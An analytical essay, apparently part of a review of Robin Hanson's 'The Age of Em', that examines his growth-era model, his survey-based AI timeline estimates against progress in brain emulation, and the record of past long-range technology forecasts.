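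A more thorough sceptic could deny that there were distinct eras of steady growth at all. The number of hunters may have depended mainly on climate and human evolution, and the number of farmers on new crops, newly cleared land and disease. If growth was irregular and merely stayed below some ceiling, a few widely spaced estimates could still look like a steady curve, and there would be no true farming growth rate to divide by. This is a serious objection to the figure of 2.3 weeks, but irregular growth in the past is a poor reason to expect growth to stay as it is now.

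### Growth that accelerates without eras

The main rival to Hanson's model has no separate eras. In it, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, because larger populations and economies produce more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The growth rate is s × y^B, where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and output becomes infinite within 2,000 years. Any *B* above zero produces hyperbolic growth, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time.

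In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Taagepera (2013) reports in *A world population growth model* that a similar curve matched 1,500 years of population growth up to 1900 and reached infinity around 2000.

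Hanson fitted a hyperbolic curve to his own data and got infinite output in 2004 and an average error of 10 per cent, far worse than either of his growth-era models. But the comparison favours the era models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and the standard hyperbolic curve has only three. It also ignores the lasting effects of chance events. A plague that kills a third of the population lowers output for generations, so a curve that is too high in one century will probably be too high in the next, and the two errors aren't separate pieces of evidence.

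Roodman addressed this by adding random shocks to the model, which occur at every moment and carry forward into later growth. He judges each observation given the one before it, so he can calculate how probable the actual history is and identify which observations the model fails to explain. Using his own estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

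Following earlier work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it omits something that will eventually matter. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could rise or fall greatly.

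When Roodman fitted his model of continuous acceleration only to earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile of its forecasts. The industrial revolution therefore looks like a real break with the past, as Hanson's model requires. Growth since 1990 has also been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts, which fits an era of constant growth better. These failures weaken the case for Roodman's model, but he didn't test Hanson's the same way, so they don't show how well it would do.

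The two models differ less about the distant future than they appear to. If Hanson's pattern continued, an era in which output doubled every 2.3 weeks would last a few months, followed by one in which it doubled in under three hours. Roodman observes that if eras kept accelerating this way, output would eventually become infinite, as in his own model. Hanson avoids this result by assuming that growth would reach fundamental physical limits, probably within a few decades.

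### Growth that adds instead of multiplying

Both models allow growth to compound, but Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity growth doesn't. They find that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it, rises by a steady amount each year rather than by the steady percentage economists usually assume. If US productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was growth of 2.5 per cent at first, but only 1.25 per cent once productivity had reached 2, forty years later. At this pace, the next doubling takes eighty years.

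They tested this by repeatedly forecasting US productivity ten years ahead with both rules. They started with 90 per cent confidence in the exponential rule, but by 2022 the evidence had shifted nearly all of that confidence to the additive rule. The additive rule's mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential rule. It also did better in almost all of the 23 countries they examined. They name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors the exception is Greece.

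If world output behaved like this, an era would have no fixed doubling time, so Hanson would have no figures like 909 and 6.3 to divide. But Jones and colleagues measured productivity, and world output also grows when there are more people and more capital. Their account also has eras, since productivity at the frontier seems to follow one straight line from 1650 to 1830, a steeper one to 1930 and a still steeper one since then. On a scale where US productivity in 1890 is 1, the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, and neither rule could have forecast the change. This supports Hanson's belief that growth occasionally shifts to a new pace, but a rise of three or four times is far smaller than his factor of 144.

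### What would count as a new era

Hanson's equations don't refer to emulations or any other invention. He mentioned nanotechnology and computers that replace most human labour as possible causes of the next mode, but the calculation would be the same without them. The arrival of language models before emulations therefore neither confirms nor refutes it. A new mode begins only when total output grows faster, so the fast growth of one industry wouldn't confirm it either. Hanson pointed out that many activities grow much faster than the economy around them, and that almost all slow down when they become large enough for the size of the whole economy to limit them.

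By that measure there was no sign of one up to 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, which is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that output should have grown by a factor of about 2.4 over those years. His CES fit implies about 2.7, because it has the world speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. De Long's adjustment for better goods, spread evenly over time, would raise the actual factor from 2 to about 2.3. That is close to the sum of exponentials, in which the next doubling time could be as long as four years, but well short of the CES fit, which Hanson preferred and which produced the estimate of 2.3 weeks.

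## Estimating which technology comes first

Unlike the growth calculation, *The Age of Em* depends on which technology comes first. If programmers built machines as capable as people before anyone could emulate a brain, those machines would probably take the jobs that ems fill in the book. So Hanson estimated how long each route would take, and put emulation within about a century and ordinary AI two to four centuries away. He began the AI estimate by asking other researchers a question.

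### Asking researchers how far they had come

In August 2012, about two decades after leaving AI research, Hanson presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that described each short video in a sentence. Human judges rated 27 per cent of its descriptions as true and 8 per cent as picking out something worth mentioning.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over twenty years his own area, the use of probability in AI, had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way from its starting point to human ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked other experts he met the same question about their fields and added their answers to the post. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because a field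 defined by what has worked will always seem to have done well.

| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
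| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint solving | Already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
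| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

### Turning a percentage into a date

An AI subfield that covers 5 per cent of the distance to human ability in twenty years needs 20 / 0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it at the same rate, and one that covers 10 per cent needs 200. Twenty of those years have already passed, leaving 380 or 180. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human ability. He thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it would need human ability in most subfields.

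In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts applied this rule to the answers of Hanson's fifteen or so respondents. The median wait was 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2392. A single answer of 5 per cent, given in 2012, produces the same date, while 4 per cent would produce 2492 and 6 per cent would produce 2325. Nobody can measure such a percentage to within one point. It isn't even clear what would count as 5 per cent of the way from a bad translation program to a good human translator.

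The sample was also small and informal. The blog Bayesian Investor recounts Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson rejected surveys with validated methods in favour of one that suited his biases. It also says Hanson chose that survey because he wanted the experts' outside view, a forecast based on the record of past cases. People who have watched a field for twenty years presumably know more about its past than its future.

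Answers to direct questions about the future are unstable. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017) describes a survey that drew 352 replies from researchers at major AI conferences. On average, they gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2062 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2139.

But some researchers in that survey also answered Hanson's question, and their answers implied a much shorter wait. AI Impacts used 107 usable replies to calculate a median of 36 years from 2020. Hanson suggested keeping only people with at least twenty years in their field. The eight who qualified had a median of 142 years, compared with 24 for the 69 people with less than ten years' experience. Newcomers may overrate the work they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent and the veterans averaged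 it with many slow years. Two-thirds of all respondents said progress was speeding up, which favours the second explanation.

Hanson's later respondents had also begun to report acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, an early tally, includes only one such report. In the later tally, four of the nine people who commented on the pace reported acceleration, all of them in May 2014 or later. Three of the four said the change had come in the previous two to five years, when researchers were turning to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Hanson recorded these answers but kept his estimate of two to four centuries.

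Even a mild acceleration makes the extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in one twenty-year period and twice as much in each period as in the one before. It then covers the whole distance in about 88 years, instead of the 400 it would need at a constant rate. Within the first period, the second decade brings only about 40 per cent more progress than the first, and a researcher looking back could easily miss that difference. If each period brings four times as much progress as the one before, the total falls to about 59 years.

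A constant pace would also require more computing than the Earth's energy could supply. In the two decades before 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If every 5 per cent of the distance to human ability takes another thousandfold increase, then 372 more years of progress would take an increase of about 10⁵⁶ times. More plausibly, each increase brings a larger share of the remaining progress as machines approach human ability. A defender of the constant pace could reply that progress was limited by a shortage of ideas rather than computing, but Hanson would find this hard to argue because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from faster hardware, which lets researchers try more ideas.

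### Many small innovations

Hanson had another reason to expect slow progress. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared technologies that take over almost completely with technologies that leave room for older ones. Asphalt carries most road traffic and gravel very little, but builders still use wood long after the arrival of steel. He thinks near-complete takeovers tend to come from one or a few key innovations with a simple common core. A technology with a lot of internal variety usually grows out of many small innovations and displaces its rivals gradually.

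Hanson expected software to take over mental work piece by piece, because mental tasks and software designs both vary enormously. He did not expect any research team to find an insight that would let it build a system better than all others at nearly everything. He called that scenario "pretty crazy", though not impossible, since it would take a far bigger single innovation than any field has seen in a long while. He had argued about this in 2008 with his co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought one project might improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson's view also influenced his advice in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI because people would understand the problem better later.

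If human-level AI needs thousands of separate tools, the average progress across many subfields is a sensible guide to when it will arrive. Brain emulation doesn't require building each tool separately, because a copied brain already has all its abilities. This was Hanson's best reason for expecting emulations to come first.

He made two claims here that have fared differently since language models arrived. One was that no team would get far ahead of the others, which has held up fairly well so far. In 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #170* that Anthropic then found its own model could also disprove it, sometimes with the same argument.

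The other claim, that broad ability would have to wait for the subfields to catch up one by one, has done much worse. Engineers now train one large network, mostly on text, and get a system that translates, writes programs and works on mathematics. They have made many small improvements to these systems, as Hanson would expect, but a single improvement often helps with many tasks at once, which an average over separate subfields doesn't account for. Using only the fastest unfinished subfield in his survey would still have misled him, since Cardie's estimate of 20 per cent for language implies human ability only in 2093.

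### A different method for emulation

Hanson estimated the date for emulation by judging when the three technologies it needs would be good enough, not by using a comparable survey. In *The Age of Em*, a talk with the same title as the book, he added that the wait depends on how much of the brain's fine structure the models have to include, but that a century or so should be enough even in the worst case.

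So he dated emulation from trends and engineering judgment but AI from reported past progress, and part of the gap between the two dates came from this difference in method. Suppose he had asked neuroscientists how far cell modelling had come in twenty years, and they had answered 1 per cent, close to Hall's figure for computer-assisted training. The same division would have put emulation nearly two thousand years away. An engineering estimate for AI, based on how much computing a brain seems to use, might have put it much less than two centuries away.

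### What Hanson said later

Hanson's caution came partly from experience. In 1983, impressive AI demonstrations persuaded him that machines would soon outthink people, and he left a physics PhD to work on AI. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he argued that similar booms had recurred every few decades for centuries, while machines kept displacing workers slowly and steadily.

Hanson repeated this after language models had begun to attract attention. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years and offered to bet on that. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. The article is undated but probably comes from the early 2020s, since it treats GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the latest news.

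By then his views had moved some way from the book. A median of 2150 is at least four decades earlier than the survey arithmetic's range of 2192 to 2392. His preference for emulation had also weakened, since "a bit more likely" is close to an even bet, while emulation would be the clear favourite if it were one century away and AI two to four. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, along with a pause in innovation that might last several centuries.

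In the article, Hanson proposed judging AI by what it earns. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI. He would start to worry when AI's share of earnings became large. His more recent comments fit this test. In May 2025 he still reported that automation data showed little change. In 2026, in remarks that Zvi quotes, he called language models the kind of research assistant that few professors ever have, good for first drafts and feedback, though they "can't be trusted on their own". When Google DeepMind's AI solved nine open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, Hanson asked how many dollars each solution was worth to society. Hanson's posts from September and October 2026 are mostly about culture and morality, and none of their titles mentions a date for AI.

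### Where the two technologies stand

AI agents can now work alone on some tasks for a long time. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), models complete software tasks that take professionals a full day, and they are improving faster than researchers can measure. The research group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for one model and warned that the tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

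Google DeepMind's AI attempted 353 of the Erdős problems and solved nine, fewer than 3 per cent, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Researchers in the conference survey had expected AI to need nearly fifty years to do original high-level mathematical research. It is arguable whether the nine solutions amount to that, but they came much sooner than most of the field expected. Hanson had forecast slower progress than his colleagues, but many of them also underestimated how fast AI would advance.

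Whether any of this counts as human-level AI depends on what it is expected to do. Zvi reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doesn't regard solving Erdős problems as true invention and thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as a person, is nowhere near. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings from before April that AI fails at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects. A system can do a day of programming and still do poorly at freelance projects, because they include vague instructions and many steps that nobody has written a test for.

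In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander counts an AI as AGI if it is intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. He argues that today's systems are already clever enough in one sense, but that they get confused and make things up. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) takes a more sceptical view, denying that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi described forecasters moving their dates closer after a new METR report. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

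Brain emulation is far behind. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts fewer than 500 people in the world who work specifically on it. The largest brain with a complete wiring diagram, finished in 2024, is the adult fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, and one of the most detailed maps of human tissue covers a cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a human brain.

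Researchers can simulate even less than they can map. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. The simulated worm can move, but the connections between its neurons have fixed strengths, so it can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm. Early simulations of certain fly circuits look promising, but nobody has emulated the whole animal.

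Those fixed connections are a serious problem for Hanson's scenario, because an em lawyer who couldn't form new memories would soon lose track of the case. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds from second to second, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days. Hanson expected the cell models to take longest, and so far he seems to be right.

The other two technologies aren't ready either. At present speeds, scanning one human brain would take a single electron microscope about 190,000 years. In the more detailed of the two cases in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, running the brain at human speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Dividing that by the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip gives about 200,000 chips. Efficient programming might reduce the number to between 10,000 and 40,000, but the first em lawyer would still cost far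 more than a human one.

### How much of the forecast has failed

Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI, which now looks very unlikely. AI would have to stay short of human level for decades while neuroscientists progressed from emulating a worm that can't learn to emulating a person who can do a job. But neither technology has arrived, and people who know the field well disagree about how close human-level AI is. The century that Hanson allowed for emulation runs until about 2116 if counted from the book's publication, and his offer to bet against human-level AI within thirty years runs until the early 2050s.

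Hanson's assumption about AI's pace has already failed, whether or not those dates prove right. At 5 to 10 per cent every twenty years, between 2012 and 2026 a typical subfield would have covered only another 3.5 to 7 per cent of the distance to human-level ability. That may be about right for robotic grasping but is hard to defend for language. The best demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 produced a true sentence about a quarter of the time, and he now uses language models as research assistants.

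None of this counts against Hanson's estimate of when emulation will arrive, which he reached separately. He could be right about the decade and still be wrong about which technology comes first. This also doesn't settle whether his account of em society is any good.

The success of AI makes the emulation estimate harder to test. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed over three and a half hours per neuron to correct the automatic tracing, or about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. Better AI could do most of that work, so emulation might arrive within the century because AI came first. But someone would still have to slice, stain and scan real brains and test the results on animals, which would probably take at least a year even if AI did all the thinking. And if AI agents can already do the work that Hanson imagined for ems, investors will have less reason to pay for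 emulation.

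## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Hanson misjudged AI's pace, but that is a single case, and he would point to a longer record. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that *Book Review* quotes, he argues that people have often foreseen the distant future. His main examples, each with a different standard of success, are a magazine article from 1900, a famous book from 1967, about a thousand technology forecasts that analysts later checked, and a software project he worked on.

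### The record Hanson cites

In 1900 the engineer John Watkins predicted what life would be like a century later. Hanson says he did a good job on many basic features of society, but gives no score. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander went through all 28 predictions and judged eight at least partly right. Watkins foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world and cameras that send pictures across it instantly. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, a world without insects, and two-day voyages to England in a cross between a submarine and a hovercraft. Alexander marked generously, accepting the prediction that Americans would grow two inches taller even though Watkins put life expectancy at fifty in the same sentence.

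Watkins wrongly predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they are inefficient, and Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition will push ems towards the best institutions. The comparison is a little unfair, since a wasteful firm can lose customers to an efficient one, while nobody gains much by being the first to simplify their spelling. But it is fairer for prediction markets, which Hanson pioneered and expects ems to use. Any firm could adopt them today, yet he has promoted them for decades with mixed results.

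*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate every item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. About 45 of the hundred items had an average rating of at least "good", including about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication. Hanson gives 50 per cent for other technology, but Albright puts every other field below about that level, so Hanson's figure is closer to an upper limit than an average.

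The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

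Kahn and Wiener were far too confident, at least on the natural reading of their text. They printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows a probability of up to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they must have given each of the 100 innovations on their main list a higher chance than that. If so, they expected more than 83 of the 100 to succeed, and about 45 did.

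The thousand forecasts come from work for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts at the Tauri Group collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess. Hanson, citing a 2013 paper by Charbonneau and colleagues, adds that even forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead beat chance, and that the milestones tended to arrive a few years early.

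The same team had got less encouraging results from a smaller set of about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, and those more than ten years out did worse than a random guess. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

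Hanson's last example is Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked electronic documents. He worked on it from 1984 to 1993 and recalls that its members correctly anticipated many key aspects of the Web. This is a participant's recollection, with no judge or scoring rule to check it. Xanadu's members were also trying to build what they predicted, but a much simpler design by Tim Berners-Lee became the Web.

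Alexander objects that everyone on Hanson's list except Watkins was looking only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most of them predicted simple numbers rather than whole societies. The second objection doesn't quite fit Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, few of which are numbers. But those are separate inventions, and a forecaster could predict them all correctly without working out how any of them would change the way people live.

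### How much depends on the scoring

Open Philanthropy later paid the same team to score forecasts about technology and other subjects, all looking at least ten years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents and counted 152 successes, or 35 per cent.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
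| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Economic forecasts did worst, which is a concern for a method that relies on economics. But more than half of them came from scenario exercises, and across all subjects scenario forecasts succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for formal models and 48 per cent for extrapolated numerical trends.

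Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast gets a window of six years, and a thirty-year forecast gets one of eighteen. Forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded 36 per cent of the time, about the same as the 34 per cent for ten-year forecasts. If every forecast had been given the same six-year window, the longest ones would probably have had a lower success rate.

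By this rule, 12 of the 32 forecasts in *The Year 2000* that Mullins could check succeeded, or 38 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent of the hundred innovations that Albright's panel rated. Futurists who graded their own forecasts reported higher accuracy. On his blog, Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines put his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 per cent, and he reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent.

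It is also hard to say what a random guess would score. If a question has three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time, but there is no such figure for a claim that some satellite system will exist by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the baselines in both the 2013 and the 2018 studies unconvincing. He had hoped to learn from old forecasts how far to trust long-range forecasting, but concluded that they provide very little evidence. Many are too vague to judge, few include probabilities, and even the most prominent exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results.

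Even a good score may be luck. The AI researchers who answered the 2016 conference survey also gave dates for 32 specific milestones. When Alexander graded them several years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the median forecasts had been too early six times and too late six times, which is about as good as such forecasts get. But when a similar panel answered the same questions in 2022, nine milestones came sooner than the panel expected and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the panel had put them four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked, which would mean the first panel happened to be asked at the right time.

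### Whether it exists and what it does

Most of these forecasts concern whether a technology will exist. Hanson assumes that it exists and forecasts its effects on society, which is a different skill. In *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, the economist Kay (1998) revisited Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and found that some of their innovations had become feasible but not common. Automated department stores were possible, he wrote, but people didn't want them. He was writing just before online shopping became common, so people may have wanted them in another form. Kay also found that someone who projected the pace of change in 1966 would have expected too much change in transport, medicines, materials and lifestyles, and too little only in electronics.

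Major studies from the 1960s onwards mostly overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000. Researchers at Berkeley Lab blame this on forecasters underestimating surprises, such as the oil embargoes of the 1970s, which led people to use energy more efficiently. Almost any economist could have predicted that people would use less oil if its price rose sharply, even though hardly any could have predicted the embargoes. This partly favours Hanson, because a conditional forecast has to predict only how people would respond to an event, not whether it will happen.

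The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran what is probably the best-designed test of forecasts about society. He asked experts about elections, growth and military spending, and gave each question a fixed set of answers so he could compare their accuracy with chance. Most of the long-term questions whose outcomes were known by 2005 looked only three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance over that range, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than people usually claim. But Tetlock's experts had to guess which way a country would go, without being given a large change whose effects they could work out.

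### Cheaper information and the shape of firms

Two older forecasts come closer to Hanson's method, because both assume cheap computing and derive its effects on companies. In *Management in the 1980's* (1958), Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler reasoned that computers and mathematical planning would let a few people at the top handle far more information. They expected large companies to become more centralised, with programs and specialists taking over much of middle managers' planning. Some middle-management jobs would lose pay and status, and others would move up into top management.

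Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, followed more than 300 large US companies from the mid-1980s into the 1990s. They found fewer levels between chief executives and division heads, and more managers who reported directly to the chief executive. This fits Leavitt and Whisler's forecast of a thinner middle management, but Rajan and Wulf took it as a sign that chief executives were delegating decisions rather than centralising them. Wulf later drew on interviews and other evidence in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) and concluded instead that executives at the top of flattened companies were making more of the decisions. Leavitt and Whisler may therefore have been right about both middle management and centralisation, but neither study shows that computers were the cause.

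In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2014) found that the two technologies had opposite effects on who made decisions in American and European manufacturing. Plant managers with better software for finding information made more decisions themselves, but they made fewer where the company had better internal networks, presumably because it was easier to ask head office. A forecaster who assumes only that computing makes information easier to find and share can't tell which effect will be larger.

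Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin (1987), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, used a simpler argument. They expected computers to lead companies to buy more from outside and do less themselves. A specialist supplier can often produce a part more cheaply than the company can, but buying takes more coordination, because somebody has to find the supplier, agree a price and check the goods. Suppose making a part in house costs £100 for production and £5 for coordination, while buying it costs £90 for the part and £20 for coordination. The company makes it, for £105 instead of £110. If computers halve the cost of coordination, making the part costs £102.50 and buying it costs £100, so the company buys it.

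This is comparative statics of the kind Hanson uses, and the early evidence supported it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, found that average firm size fell in industries that had invested more in computers. Lorin Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries*, studied 549 large companies and found that heavier users of computers did substantially fewer stages of production in-house. Both results are correlations, and companies that were already buying more from outside may have needed more computers.

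*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) shows that sales in most US industries became more concentrated in a few firms after 1982. This does not strictly contradict the 1987 forecast that markets would gain ground on hierarchies, because a giant company can still buy most of its parts. But someone who read that forecast in 1987 would be unlikely to have expected a company like Amazon.

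### Forecasting one year at a time

Recent forecasters of AI have mostly worked differently. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He started with the technology of the day, made his best guess about the next year, treated that guess as true, and went on to the year after. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the results with him.

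Most of Kokotajlo's technical forecasts were accurate. He expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model by 2023 and to earn it back. He also expected them to shift from making models larger to letting models work longer before answering, with several copies checking one another's work, and he predicted useful AI assistants in 2026. He wrongly expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He also thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did.

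Kokotajlo's forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, much heavier censorship and, by 2026, an internet split into separate systems for people with different politics. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he says AI's actual influence on opinion is very hard to measure. Part of his explanation is that in 2021 many technology companies were moderating political speech in ways that favoured the left, and he assumed they would continue. Several of them stopped and some changed sides, so that mistake was mainly about American politics.

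Kokotajlo and several colleagues used the same approach in *AI 2027* (April 2025). His organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated very roughly that measurable progress had run at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress would take about eighteen months. The forecasters were again grading themselves, and on the easiest part of the scenario to predict, the months just after they wrote it.

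Each year added to a year-by-year forecast makes the whole forecast less likely to be right. If each year has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of getting five in a row is about 33 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims, but he finds that writing the story exposes gaps in his thinking and raises questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked.

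Hanson skips the intermediate years and forecasts the new equilibrium. Getting part of the adjustment wrong, such as the temporary peak in the river town's house prices, wouldn't spoil that kind of forecast, as long as the adjustment finishes. But nobody can check his account of em wages until ems exist, whereas Kokotajlo could start checking his essay after a year.

Roughly a third to a half of published long-range forecasts seem to come true around the predicted date, and the best of them extend a trend that was already visible. This is weak evidence about Hanson's method, because hardly anyone has forecast a society from one assumed technology that later arrived. The forecasts of 1958 and 1987 come closest, and people may remember them partly because they turned out fairly well. They give some reason to trust economic theory on the direction in which one institution will change, but much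 less on the size of the change. None of these cases tests a forecast as broad and detailed as *The Age of Em*.

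## What a wrong date says about conditional forecasts

Hanson has a bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether brain emulations will arrive before human-level AI of any other kind. Barnett asked for odds on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and the 71 people who answered gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance. If they are right, emulations are very unlikely to come first, as his book assumes they will. But the bet tests only that assumption, and most of the book is about what would follow if it were true.

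Write A for the premise and C for one of its consequences. P(A) is the chance that the premise comes true. P(C|A), read as "the probability of C given A", is the chance of the consequence in the futures where it does. The chance of getting both is the product:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C|A)

Suppose the river town's economist gives the bridge a 60 per cent chance of opening and, if it opens, gives the ferry a 90 per cent chance of losing most of its passengers. The chance of both is 54 per cent. Then the council runs short of money, and the bridge's chance of opening falls to 10 per cent. The chance of both falls to 9 per cent, but the conditional chance stays at 90 per cent, because the council's finances don't affect what ferry passengers will do once they can drive across.

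If the council had lost interest because the largest employer on the far bank was closing, the economist would have reason to revise a conditional forecast as well as the odds of the bridge opening. Even with the bridge, fewer people would want to live on the far bank, so house prices there would rise by less than she said. Her forecast about the ferry would still stand. When a premise becomes less likely, she has to ask why, then check each consequence against the reason.

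Hanson's mistake about the date may be a reason to doubt his forecasts of the consequences. He may have used the same mistaken assumption for both, or the mistake may be a sign that his judgement is generally poor.

### Bets that nobody wins

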